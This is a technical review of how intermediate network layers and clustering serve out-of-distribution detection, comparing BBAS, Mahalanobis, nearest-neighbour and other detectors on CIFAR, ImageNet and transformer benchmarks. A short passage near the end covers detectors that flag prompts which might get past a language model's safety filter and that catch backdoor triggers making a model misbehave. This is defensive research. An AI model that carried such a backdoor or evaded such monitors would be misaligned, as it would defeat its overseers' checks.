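Each unit in a convolutional layer depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Layers that shrink the grid of units make receptive fields grow faster. Nine pixels can show an edge or a colour but not a wheel, so early layers respond to fine detail and deep layers to larger structures.

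Training only requires the network to separate the classes by its last layer, so images of different classes can lie close together in the early layers. *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2022) gives the example of a baseball player and a soccer player, who share simple body shapes, sportswear and a grass background.

An input can look ordinary at one layer and unfamiliar at another. Heavy noise on a photograph of a truck changes how the early layers respond to almost every small patch, yet the late layers may still respond much as they do to a clean photograph. A sharp photograph of an animal the network never learned has ordinary edges and colours, so it can stand out only in later layers, if at all.

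Deeper layers never gain information about the input, because each layer computes its output from the previous one. If an image of a dog and an image of a cat have identical features at one layer, they have identical features at every later layer. (In networks with shortcut connections, this applies to the outputs of whole blocks.) Early layers can therefore preserve a difference that the penultimate layer has lost. But a distance-based detector also needs that difference to be large compared with the ordinary variation among training images, and much of the variation in early layers is unrelated to class.

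Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 separates familiar from unfamiliar images. They reduced each layer's features $a_i$ to one number, the energy, $-\log\sum_i e^{a_i}$. They compared the output layer with the best hidden layer and also tried combining all the layers' energies.

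| Energy used as the score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen from the test results | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| All layers, nearest-neighbour distance | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.77% | 86.24% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53% | 87.59% |

The best layers for detecting images of new classes tended to be late ones, while the first layers did well on corrupted copies of the familiar images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The best-layer row is an upper bound and not the performance of a usable detector, because Guglielmo and Masana picked the layer after seeing the results. They also used the results to decide whether high or low energy should mark an image as unfamiliar, since some of the best layers gave unfamiliar images lower energy. Without that knowledge, combining all the layers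 did worse than using the output alone.

On ImageNet, *Catalyst* (2026) reports a simpler pattern for a detector based on a layer's activation statistics. The statistics of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily in the first three of ResNet-50's four stages and were well separated only in the last. The paper reports the same trend for every network and OOD set tested. However, both studies reduce a layer to very few numbers, so a layer that fails in them could still work with distances between full feature vectors.

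*How to know when machine learning does not know* (cleverhans, 2019) includes an interactive demonstration that gradually changes an image to fool a three-layer network. The image moves close to training images of the wrong class at the output layer first, then at the second layer, and last at the first layer. Partway through, the image resembles different classes at different layers, which a detector can use as a warning.

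### Three ways to combine layers

A detector that monitors several layers can give each layer its own clusters and threshold, and flag an input if any layer raises an alarm. It can also concatenate the features of all the layers into one vector and treat that vector as a single layer. A third option is to compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score at each layer and add or average the scores.

Henzinger and colleagues chose a separate monitor for each layer. They acknowledge that joined vectors are more precise because they record how features in different layers relate. But they consider those relations less important, given a network's hierarchical structure, and note that longer vectors are harder to cluster.

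For box detectors, joining the layers and monitoring them separately can give different results only if a class has more than one cluster. With one cluster, an input lies inside the joined box exactly when it lies inside the box at every layer. With several clusters, separate monitors can accept an input that matches different clusters at different layers. Suppose a class has clusters $A$ and $B$, and each of two layers has one feature. Members of $A$ have values from 0 to 1 at both layers, and members of $B$ have values from 2 to 3 at both. An input with 0.5 at the first layer and 2.5 at the second fits $A$ at the first and $B$ at the second, so both monitors accept it. A joined box detector rejects it because neither cluster's box contains that combination.

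Adding up box scores from separate monitors has the same weakness. If $s_\ell(C)$ is the exceedance count at layer $\ell$ for cluster $C$, then

$$\sum_\ell \min_C s_\ell(C)\;\le\;\min_C\sum_\ell s_\ell(C).$$

The left side uses the closest cluster for each layer separately, while the right side, which BBAS computes, uses a single cluster for all the layers. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. BBAS avoids most of the clustering problem that worried Henzinger and colleagues because it doesn't cluster on the full joined vector.

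A Mahalanobis detector has more covariance entries to estimate when the layers' features are joined into one vector. Four layers with 512 features each, scored separately, need four covariance matrices with a total of 525,312 distinct entries, but the joined vector needs one matrix with about 2.1 million. Adding the four squared distances is equivalent to using the joined matrix with all the covariances between layers set to zero.

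Scores from different layers also need a common scale before they are added. If features are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of about 11 at a layer with 64 features and 32 at a layer with 512. Suppose an input's squared distance is four standard deviations above average at the narrow layer and average at the wide one. If the layers vary independently, the plain sum is only 1.3 standard deviations above its average. Dividing each squared distance by its own standard deviation before adding raises this to 2.8.

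### What does an extra monitor cost in false alarms?

With separate monitors, adding a layer can never remove an alarm, so false alarms stay level or rise. Suppose four monitors each flag 2% of familiar inputs. If their errors are independent, the share of familiar inputs that at least one monitor flags is

$$1-0.98^4\approx 7.8\%.$$

The total false-alarm rate stays at 2% if the monitors always flag the same inputs and reaches 8% if they never flag the same one. Layers of one network are related, so the true rate usually lies between these two values, and the user has to measure it on held-out familiar data.

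Setting each of the four monitors to a 0.5% false-alarm rate guarantees a combined rate of at most 2%, but the higher thresholds also make each monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs. A less wasteful approach is to standardise the layer scores, take the largest for each input, and set a single threshold for it on held-out data, which accounts for any overlap between the monitors' false alarms.

The benefit of monitoring several layers also depends on how much their detections overlap. If four monitors each catch half of the unfamiliar inputs, together they catch 94% when their detections are independent but only 50% when they all catch the same inputs. The most useful layer to add is therefore one that catches inputs the others miss, even if it isn't the best layer on its own.

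Henzinger and colleagues compared choices of monitored layers on MNIST. They trained networks on between two and nine of the ten digits, treated the remaining digits as unfamiliar, and put boxes on the last three hidden layers. They tried all seven combinations of these layers, accepting an input only if it fell inside a box at every monitored layer. When the network was trained on many digits, the last layer alone was precise enough. When it was trained on few, combining layers caught more unfamiliar digits than any single layer did.

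One possible reason is that a network trained on only two digits needs to preserve few differences between digits by its last layer, while earlier layers may still contain the others. Henzinger and colleagues also report that most of the extra warnings were correct, but this is weaker evidence. With two known digits, about 80% of the test images are unfamiliar, so extra warnings raised at random would also be correct about 80% of the time.

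### Adding layers to BBAS

Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer and added convolutional layers one at a time, working backwards. They used the exceedance count for the predicted class as the score.

| Monitored layers (AUROC in %) | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
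| Plus last convolutional layer | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| Plus last two (default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| Plus last three | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| Plus last four | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Monitoring more layers improved far-OOD detection by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, with most of the gain coming from the first three added layers. On near-OOD images, it raised CIFAR-10 results by at most 0.7 points and lowered CIFAR-100 results by 3.4 points.

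According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, the difference arises because near-OOD images show everyday objects with much the same edges, colours and textures as the training data, so features that describe small patches can't separate the two. Images of digits, house numbers and surface patterns differ from the training data in those respects.

A simple calculation shows how useless features can do harm. Suppose a detector counts exceedances over 500 independent features. Each feature exceeds its range for 8% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, which gives an AUROC of about 87%. Now add 1,500 features from another layer:

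- If the new features also have rates of 8% and 10%, the AUROC rises to about 99%.
- If they exceed their ranges for 8% of both kinds of input, the AUROC falls to about 72%, because they add random variation to the count without widening the gap between the two groups.

Real features are correlated, so the actual changes are smaller. The calculation may also explain why near-OOD detection got worse only on CIFAR-100. By the earlier estimate for randomly drawn clusters, a familiar image falls outside its box on about 8.6% of features on CIFAR-100 and 2.8% on CIFAR-10, so each useless feature adds about three times as much variance to the count on CIFAR-100.

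However, depth can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100, 1.9 of the 3.4 points lost on near-OOD inputs came from adding the deepest convolutional layer. Its channels cover large parts of the image and feed almost directly into the penultimate layer.

Adding convolutional layers also changed the kind of feature. BBAS describes a convolutional layer by minima, maxima and activation fractions, and fractions alone had reached only 72.1% on these near-OOD sets. Adding one layer with 512 channels also cuts the penultimate layer's share of the features from 100% to 25%, and adding four cuts it to about 8%. Weighting each layer equally in the score, whatever its number of features, would help to show how much of the loss comes from this smaller share.

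The test also covers only a small part of the network. The four added layers appear from the description to be ResNet-18's last four main convolutions, which all belong to the last of its four stages. If so, the results show the effect of monitoring layers slightly further back, but not the early layers that respond to single edges and colours.

Yahiaoui and colleagues monitored two convolutional layers by default for CIFAR, even though three did better in three of the four columns and only 0.4 points worse in the other. For ImageNet they monitored only one.

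### Which classes share a cluster at every layer?

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), from 2018, finds the training images closest to a new input at each layer and checks whether they belong to the same class throughout. Lehmann and Ebner replaced this search with clusters to make it faster. Their method prepares each layer as follows:

1. Compress the layer's features to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance, and then to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
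2. Divide the compressed features with k-means, using the silhouette to choose K from values near the number of classes.
3. Record which classes occur in each cluster, leaving out any class whose share is no more than a threshold $t$.

A new input falls into one cluster at each layer. If no class appears in all of those clusters, the input gets a credibility of zero. Otherwise, for each shared class, the method finds the proportion of that class's images in a held-out calibration set that fell into the same cluster as the input at each layer. It averages these proportions over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose clusters have a clear majority class, and reports the highest average.

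The table gives mean credibility, which should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | DkNN | Clusters, $t=0.05$ | Clusters, $t=0.1$ | Time for familiar images: DkNN / clusters, $t=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / KMNIST | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 304 s / 24 s |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.15 | 1,138 s / 83 s |
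| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 681 s / 143 s |

Clustering was between about 5 and 14 times faster. It is less clear whether it detected unfamiliar images equally well, because averages don't show how much the two sets of scores overlap, and Lehmann and Ebner don't report AUROC.

The drop on CIFAR-10 at $t=0.1$ probably happens because early layers rule out the correct class. If an early layer completely mixes ten equally common classes, each class makes up about 10% of every cluster. A 10% threshold then removes roughly half of the classes, often including the right one, and a familiar image can get zero credibility. The layer weights reduce an early layer's influence on the average, but any single layer can still rule out a class.

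### Rare paths through the clusters

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes an input by its path, the cluster it falls into at each layer (such as 2 → 5 → 1), and treats a rare path as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Kroeger and Bindschaedler designed the method mainly to explain what networks do. Their detection version summarises each layer's features by six numbers (the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length) and fits a Gaussian mixture to those summaries. If an input's likelihood at a layer is unusually low for its cluster, the method replaces the cluster number with −1. It flags the input if few training images followed the same path.

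A path records which clusters occur together, so this method can catch the mixture of $A$ and $B$ that separate monitors accept. But each added layer multiplies the number of possible paths by its number of clusters. In a separate experiment on a vision transformer, three layers with 20 clusters each and one with 100 allowed 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. A new image of a familiar kind can easily take a path that no training image took. The share of training images whose path no other training image shares gives a rough estimate of how often this will happen.

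Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the detector on small convolutional networks trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They averaged the results over seven unfamiliar datasets, including two kinds of pure noise.

| Familiar data | Cluster paths: AUROC / FPR95 | Rival with the highest AUROC: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 97% / 7% | 94% / 25% (ODIN, an adjusted softmax score) |
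| SVHN | 97% / 6% | 96% / 21% (softmax confidence) |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% / 7% | 79% / 84% (DkNN) |

The CIFAR-10 margin is very large, but the comparison gives cluster paths an advantage. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using 10,000 images from a large random collection that is also one of the seven test sets. Another test set, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so detecting it largely means recognising that its photographs come from a different source.

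The six-number summary also discards which features responded. Two vectors with the same values in a different order get the same summary, even if one represents a frog and the other a truck. The detector therefore measures whether the overall pattern of activity is normal, so it may be worse at detecting new classes that produce normal-looking activity. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the layers by intuition, starting where they expected features to relate directly to the class, and did not test other choices extensively.

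*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that keeps more of the information at each layer. MACS compresses each layer's input using the directions that the layer's weights amplify most, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the result. It uses the clusters to estimate the probability of each class at that layer. The estimates from all the layers form a grid, which MACS compares with the typical grid for the predicted class.

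MACS needs no unfamiliar examples, and it chooses the number of clusters at each layer by how well the clusters predict the class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and VGG16, an older convolutional network, it reached an AUROC of 85% on Places365 and 81% on SVHN. Softmax confidence reached 84% and 82%, so monitoring 13 layers barely helped. On a vision transformer, MACS reached 88% on Places365, against 84% for softmax confidence, and the two tied on SVHN.

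### When a layer has no distinct clusters

Clustering can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when the clusters mean little. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted bits from radio signals. They used HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that finds dense groups at several scales and leaves the remaining points unassigned. An input counts as unfamiliar if it falls outside every cluster.

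The baseline describes each channel by its average response. The refined version estimates the whole distribution of the channel's responses and compares inputs by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The unfamiliar signals came from simulated radio channels with echoes spread over a longer time than in training.

| Share of signals inside a cluster | Baseline | Refined version |
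|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 15.6% | 2 signals |

The refined version accepted almost no unfamiliar signals, but the false-alarm rate rose from 8.2% to 21.0%. A stricter threshold on the baseline would also have rejected more signals, both familiar and unfamiliar. Without a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, these figures don't show that the refined version ranks signals better.

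Tuononen and colleagues found no strong cluster structure in the receiver. When HDBSCAN was set to leave few points unassigned, it put nearly all the signals in one large group. In two-dimensional plots, the signals formed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, which fits the way conventional receivers gradually adapt to noise. HDBSCAN was therefore mostly marking where the training data were dense, and splitting the band into more clusters would have added boundaries that aren't in the data.

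### Choosing layers without unfamiliar examples

Layer weights fitted to the wrong unfamiliar data can make a good detector useless. Capelli and colleagues tested the multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which learns from OOD examples how much weight to give each layer. On the vision transformer, weights learned from Places365 gave an AUROC of 99% on Places365, but weights learned from house numbers gave 3%, meaning that the detector almost always rated scenes as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. The simple version, which uses only the features just before the output and needs no layer weights, scored 97%.

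In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) choose layers using only unlabelled familiar images. They work mainly with CLIP, and at several depths they measure how confidently it matches an image to the written description of a class. For every combination of layers that includes the last layer, they average the confidence scores and draw a histogram for the familiar images. They pick the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are concentrated in few bins.

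With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, this lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 42.3% to 30.7% on one version of CLIP and from 45.6% to 29.0% on another. For the first version, FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on the SUN scenes.

Low entropy is an indirect guide to which layers detect unfamiliar inputs. A layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing. Averaging a useful score with that constant score would also squeeze the scores into fewer fixed-width bins without changing how they rank the inputs. Always including the last layer limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

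The approach described earlier for choosing K, which leaves out some training classes and treats them as unfamiliar, could also select layers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* reports consistent improvements over simpler tuning methods for detectors with many settings, but only comparable results for those with few. Layer weights add many settings, so the approach is promising for tuning them. But left-out classes tend to resemble near-OOD images, so selecting BBAS layers this way on CIFAR-100 would probably favour the penultimate layer alone, which had the worst far-OOD result in the ablation.

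A detector can also choose layers separately for each input. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) use artificial unfamiliar examples to train a small network, called a router, that selects which CLIP layers to use and always includes the last. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, the method's average FPR95 was 18.9%, 8.8 points better than the strongest comparable method that learns its text descriptions.

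### Transformers and language models

The last layer is a better default in vision transformers than one might expect from the convolutional results. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested single layers in seven families of models, most of them transformers, and found that intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. Combining three to six well-chosen layers helped CLIP most and hardly changed the results for transformers trained on class labels.

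They link this to how the layers differ. In CLIP, features change steadily with depth but the predictions stay fairly consistent, so each layer adds some new evidence. In label-trained transformers, neighbouring layers are more alike, and the early layers' predictions are spread almost evenly over the classes. But those early predictions came from applying the network's final classifier to features it was never trained on. Measuring an early layer's distance to clusters of that layer's own features would avoid this mismatch and might capture more information.

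Distance scores give this possibility some support. *TrustMix* (2026) averages Mahalanobis distances over a network's blocks and reports that, in deeper networks, this gives a better OOD signal than the last layer alone. For transformers, it uses the outputs of every block and the final normalisation layer. BBAS uses only the last block of a transformer, so its transformer results don't test the choice of layer.

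Some detectors for language models monitor a single layer, and others monitor every layer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which flags unfamiliar prompts that might get past a safety filter, averages the features of all the tokens at the second-to-last layer. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the closer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes a mean and covariance at every layer from trusted examples.

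When the type of model can vary, it is useful to read every layer because a fixed choice that suits one model could miss the signal in another. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and found the strongest signal in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2.

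The method scores the change in features from each layer to the next, dividing each feature's deviation by its usual spread. It standardises the layer scores and combines them using a Ledoit–Wolf estimate of their covariance, so that layers with the same evidence don't count as independent warnings. It sets the threshold from clean calibration data, without examples of the backdoor.

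## How do cluster-based detectors compare with the alternatives?

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared BBAS, their bounding-box detector, with Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and confidence-based detectors on OpenOOD. BBAS clearly outperformed the others on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K, SCALE, which uses no clusters, did better. Most of the lead on CIFAR-100 came from monitoring extra layers, and no published test isolates the effect of the clusters.

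### The OpenOOD results

All the detectors in the comparison work on already trained networks: the ResNet-18 classifiers that OpenOOD distributes for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't use the validation data that OpenOOD supplies for tuning. They took the other detectors' results from the OpenOOD leaderboard and the original papers, so some differences in set-up may remain.

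The main rivals include the ordinary Mahalanobis detector with a shared covariance, the relative version that subtracts the distance to the overall mean, and nearest neighbours. The other four work as follows:

- The multi-layer ensemble combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers.
- GEN measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the likeliest classes.
- ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation.
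- SCALE rescales the penultimate-layer features by a factor that depends on the input, then computes a score from the new logits.

| Detector (AUROC in %, near-OOD / far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Multi-layer ensemble | 60.43 / 73.90 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 54.32 / 69.27 | 49.67 / 67.52 |
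| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| GEN | 88.20 / 91.35 | 81.31 / 79.68 | 83.68 / 91.36 | 76.85 / 89.76 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| SCALE | 84.84 / 86.39 | 80.99 / 81.42 | 84.84 / 93.98 | 81.36 / 96.53 |
| BBAS, averaged count | 90.74 / 94.50 | 79.96 / 88.65 | 83.58 / 94.83 | 78.60 / 95.11 |
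| BBAS, averaged distance | 90.76 / 95.08 | 80.26 / 87.55 | 84.09 / 95.07 | 77.90 / 95.13 |

On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, the averaged count reached an AUROC of 88.65%, compared with 82.40% for nearest neighbours. It accepted 42.2% of unfamiliar images (FPR95), while nearest neighbours accepted 53.7%. Its AUROC was 9.3 points higher on surface patterns and 8.0 higher on house numbers, but only 2.0 higher on the Places365 scenes, where relative Mahalanobis did better than BBAS.

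On ImageNet-1K, SCALE scored 96.53% on the far-OOD sets and 81.36% on the near-OOD sets, while the better version of BBAS scored 95.13% and 78.60%. BBAS still did much better than nearest neighbours on both groups of sets.

Averaged BBAS has the highest AUROC of the distance-based methods on near-OOD images, although its lead over nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 is less than 0.1 points. Relative Mahalanobis has a better FPR95 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, so Yahiaoui and colleagues' description of averaged BBAS as the best distance-based method for near-OOD images holds for AUROC but not for FPR95. On ImageNet-200, for example, relative Mahalanobis accepted 54.0% of near-OOD images and BBAS at least 57.5%.

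The SCALE results for CIFAR need some caution. The detailed CIFAR-10 table gives SCALE an AUROC of 98.7% on house numbers, 95.0% on surface patterns and 91.7% on scenes, but an average of only 86.4% over the four far-OOD sets. These figures are consistent only if SCALE scored about 60% on MNIST, the fourth set, for which the table has no figure. More likely, the numbers come from different experiments.

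### Why the multi-layer ensemble did badly

The multi-layer ensemble had the lowest AUROC in the table on every group of test sets, even though it uses more of the network than ordinary Mahalanobis does. (The main table in the BBAS paper gives both detectors 74.25% on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, but the ensemble's results on the individual sets average 67.52%.) Despite its low averages, the ensemble detected MNIST digits almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 99.2%, but it reached only 52.5% on scenes. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 98.2% and 42.3%, so it usually rated scenes as more familiar than images from the training classes.

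A likely reason is that early layers dominate the combined score. White digits on a black background differ from photographs in their simplest features, while scenes contain edges and colours similar to those in CIFAR images. BBAS also monitors several layers, but on CIFAR it adds only the last two convolutional ones. Combining Mahalanobis scores from different depths may still work despite the poor result, since *Don't Collapse Your Features* favours a multi-scale Mahalanobis detector.

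### Results on vision transformers

On two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, BBAS was the best detector of near-OOD images in the comparison:

| Detector (AUROC in %, near-OOD / far-OOD) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 79.04 / 92.60 | 75.18 / 91.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.09 / 92.60 | 78.34 / 92.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.11 / 90.81 | 71.62 / 89.37 |
| GEN | 76.30 / 91.35 | 78.97 / 90.98 |
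| ViM | 77.03 / 92.84 | 75.24 / 93.20 |
| ASH | 53.21 / 51.56 | 46.47 / 44.64 |
| BBAS, averaged count | 82.33 / 92.02 | 83.02 / 92.98 |
| BBAS, averaged distance | 81.20 / 92.14 | 82.33 / 93.03 |

ViM did slightly better on the far-OOD sets. Ordinary Mahalanobis, which was poor on the ResNet-50, was close to the best on both transformers.

ASH, a forerunner of SCALE that also sets small activations to zero, fell to around chance, although it had reached 95.74% on the far-OOD sets with the ResNet-50. Yahiaoui and colleagues had no SCALE results for transformers, but *MahaVar* reports an average AUROC of 63.6% for SCALE on the larger Swin-B and 68.6% on a ViT-B. SCALE's lead on the ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a transformer.

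### How much of the gain comes from clustering?

BBAS differs from the nearest-neighbour detector in at least three ways. It replaces stored vectors with boxes around clusters, monitors more layers, and averages its scores over the classes. Results for intermediate versions of BBAS, all of which use the exceedance count, show the effect of making these changes one at a time.

| Detector (AUROC in %) | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD |
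|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, penultimate layer | 92.96 | 90.64 | 82.40 | 80.18 |
| Boxes, penultimate layer | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| Boxes, two convolutional layers added | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| Boxes, with class averaging as well | 94.50 | 90.74 | 88.65 | 79.96 |

On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, BBAS gained 6.3 points over nearest neighbours. Switching to boxes accounts for 1.1 points, which is close to the variation of 0.9 between runs. The convolutional layers added 4.6 points, and class averaging added 0.6. In the other three columns, boxes on the penultimate layer did slightly worse than nearest neighbours. That is still a good result for a summary that needs far less storage, but it doesn't suggest that boxes describe the training features better than the features themselves do.

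Even the switch to boxes may not test the penultimate layer alone. The results match, to the second decimal, those of a version that puts only penultimate-layer features in the boxes but clusters on activation fractions from the convolutional layers. The two are probably the same experiment, and if so, the convolutional layers helped to form the clusters.

On the ImageNet sets, class averaging mattered most. The basic count scored 91.52% on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, below nearest neighbours at 93.16%, but averaging raised it to 94.83%. On ImageNet-1K, the count beat nearest neighbours by 4.9 points, of which 3.3 came from averaging.

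Averaging over classes doesn't require clusters within them. A Mahalanobis detector also produces a distance for every class and could weight those distances by the network's probabilities. *MahaVar* instead starts from Mahalanobis distances on features scaled to length one and measures how much an input's distances to the class means vary. Familiar inputs tend to be close to one mean and far from the rest, so their distances vary more. Accounting for this variation raised the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks from 87.75% to 88.64%, with a single mean per class. Unlike BBAS, *MahaVar* tuned its settings on OpenOOD's validation data.

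Scaling the features to length one may also contribute to BBAS's advantage over ordinary Mahalanobis. BBAS scales everything except the activation fractions this way, whereas the Mahalanobis detector in its comparison uses raw features. In *MahaVar*'s tests on CIFAR-100, this scaling alone raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis from 66.85% to 82.75%, well above the 78.35% for nearest neighbours. Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't include the scaled version, which Müller and Hein had published the year before. The BBAS and *MahaVar* results can't be compared directly, because their scores for nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 differ by about three points.

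The most important missing result is for one box per class, with the same layers and averaging. Changing only K, the number of clusters per class, in BBAS could provide the whole comparison, from one box per class to nearest neighbours. Yahiaoui and colleagues varied K, but they present the results as curves and don't break down the final gains.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds the same new score to several existing detectors, including relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, while keeping the trained network, data split and random seed fixed. Comparing cluster-based detectors with the alternatives requires a similar design, which could add clustering to each detector in turn.

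### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

The best detector for one network is often not the best for another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained in three ways, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They classed the unfamiliar sets as near, middle or far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space, and looked for groups of detectors that were statistically tied for first place.

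On VGG-13, scores computed from the logits did best on the near sets. On the middle and far sets, methods that compare features with class means, class boundaries or similar training examples were also among the best. On the transformer, by contrast, the best detectors for the middle and far sets mostly measured how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation.

Length-one scaling improved Mahalanobis in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the transformer, but the scaled version rarely tied for first place. In a separate test on ImageNet models, the scaled version was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more than any other. The ranking can also change between networks with the same architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Krumpl and colleagues in which no detector was best for all 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different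 recipes.

They link these changes to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to pull each class's features towards their mean while spreading the means evenly apart. Networks with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Class-mean and boundary methods did better when collapse was stronger.

They then used measurements of collapse to recommend detectors without using any unfamiliar images. Their method learned from the VGG-13 networks, then produced a shortlist of about eight detectors for each new ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22 than the strongest fixed choice did. But this compares the best of eight detectors with a single one, and a user without unfamiliar images wouldn't know which of the eight to pick. Compared with random shortlists of the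 same size, the improvement was 36% on the near and middle sets and 65% on the far sets. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the recommendations were about as good as random shortlists.

The study didn't test any box, k-means or plain nearest-neighbour detectors, so it can't show where BBAS would rank. But it does show that generalising from BBAS's results is risky, since they come from two kinds of ResNet and two transformers, all trained as ordinary classifiers. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to choose detectors on a limited budget, also questions whether a detector's success on a benchmark is stable enough for users to rely on.

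### Harder images and other kinds of data

Every existing detector has a high error rate on a newer benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). It contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. More than half of the images show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed of dog. All the images went through ImageNet's original selection, so a detector can't succeed merely by detecting differences between data sources.

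Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination of detector and network accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. On one strong network, EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% of the images in NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

Mahalanobis methods had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks, always with features scaled to length one. On the largest network, DINOv3-7B, ordinary Mahalanobis accepted 93.0% of the unfamiliar images. Scaling the features lowered this to 74.8%, and also using the relative distance lowered it to 64.4%. Nearest neighbours accepted between 75.3% and 91.5%, depending on the network. With only 655 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is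 better.

The benchmark included no box or k-means detector, but it showed that a Mahalanobis detector with one mean per class can be strong when it uses scaled features and relative distances. OpenOOD's older Mahalanobis results are therefore too weak a baseline for BBAS.

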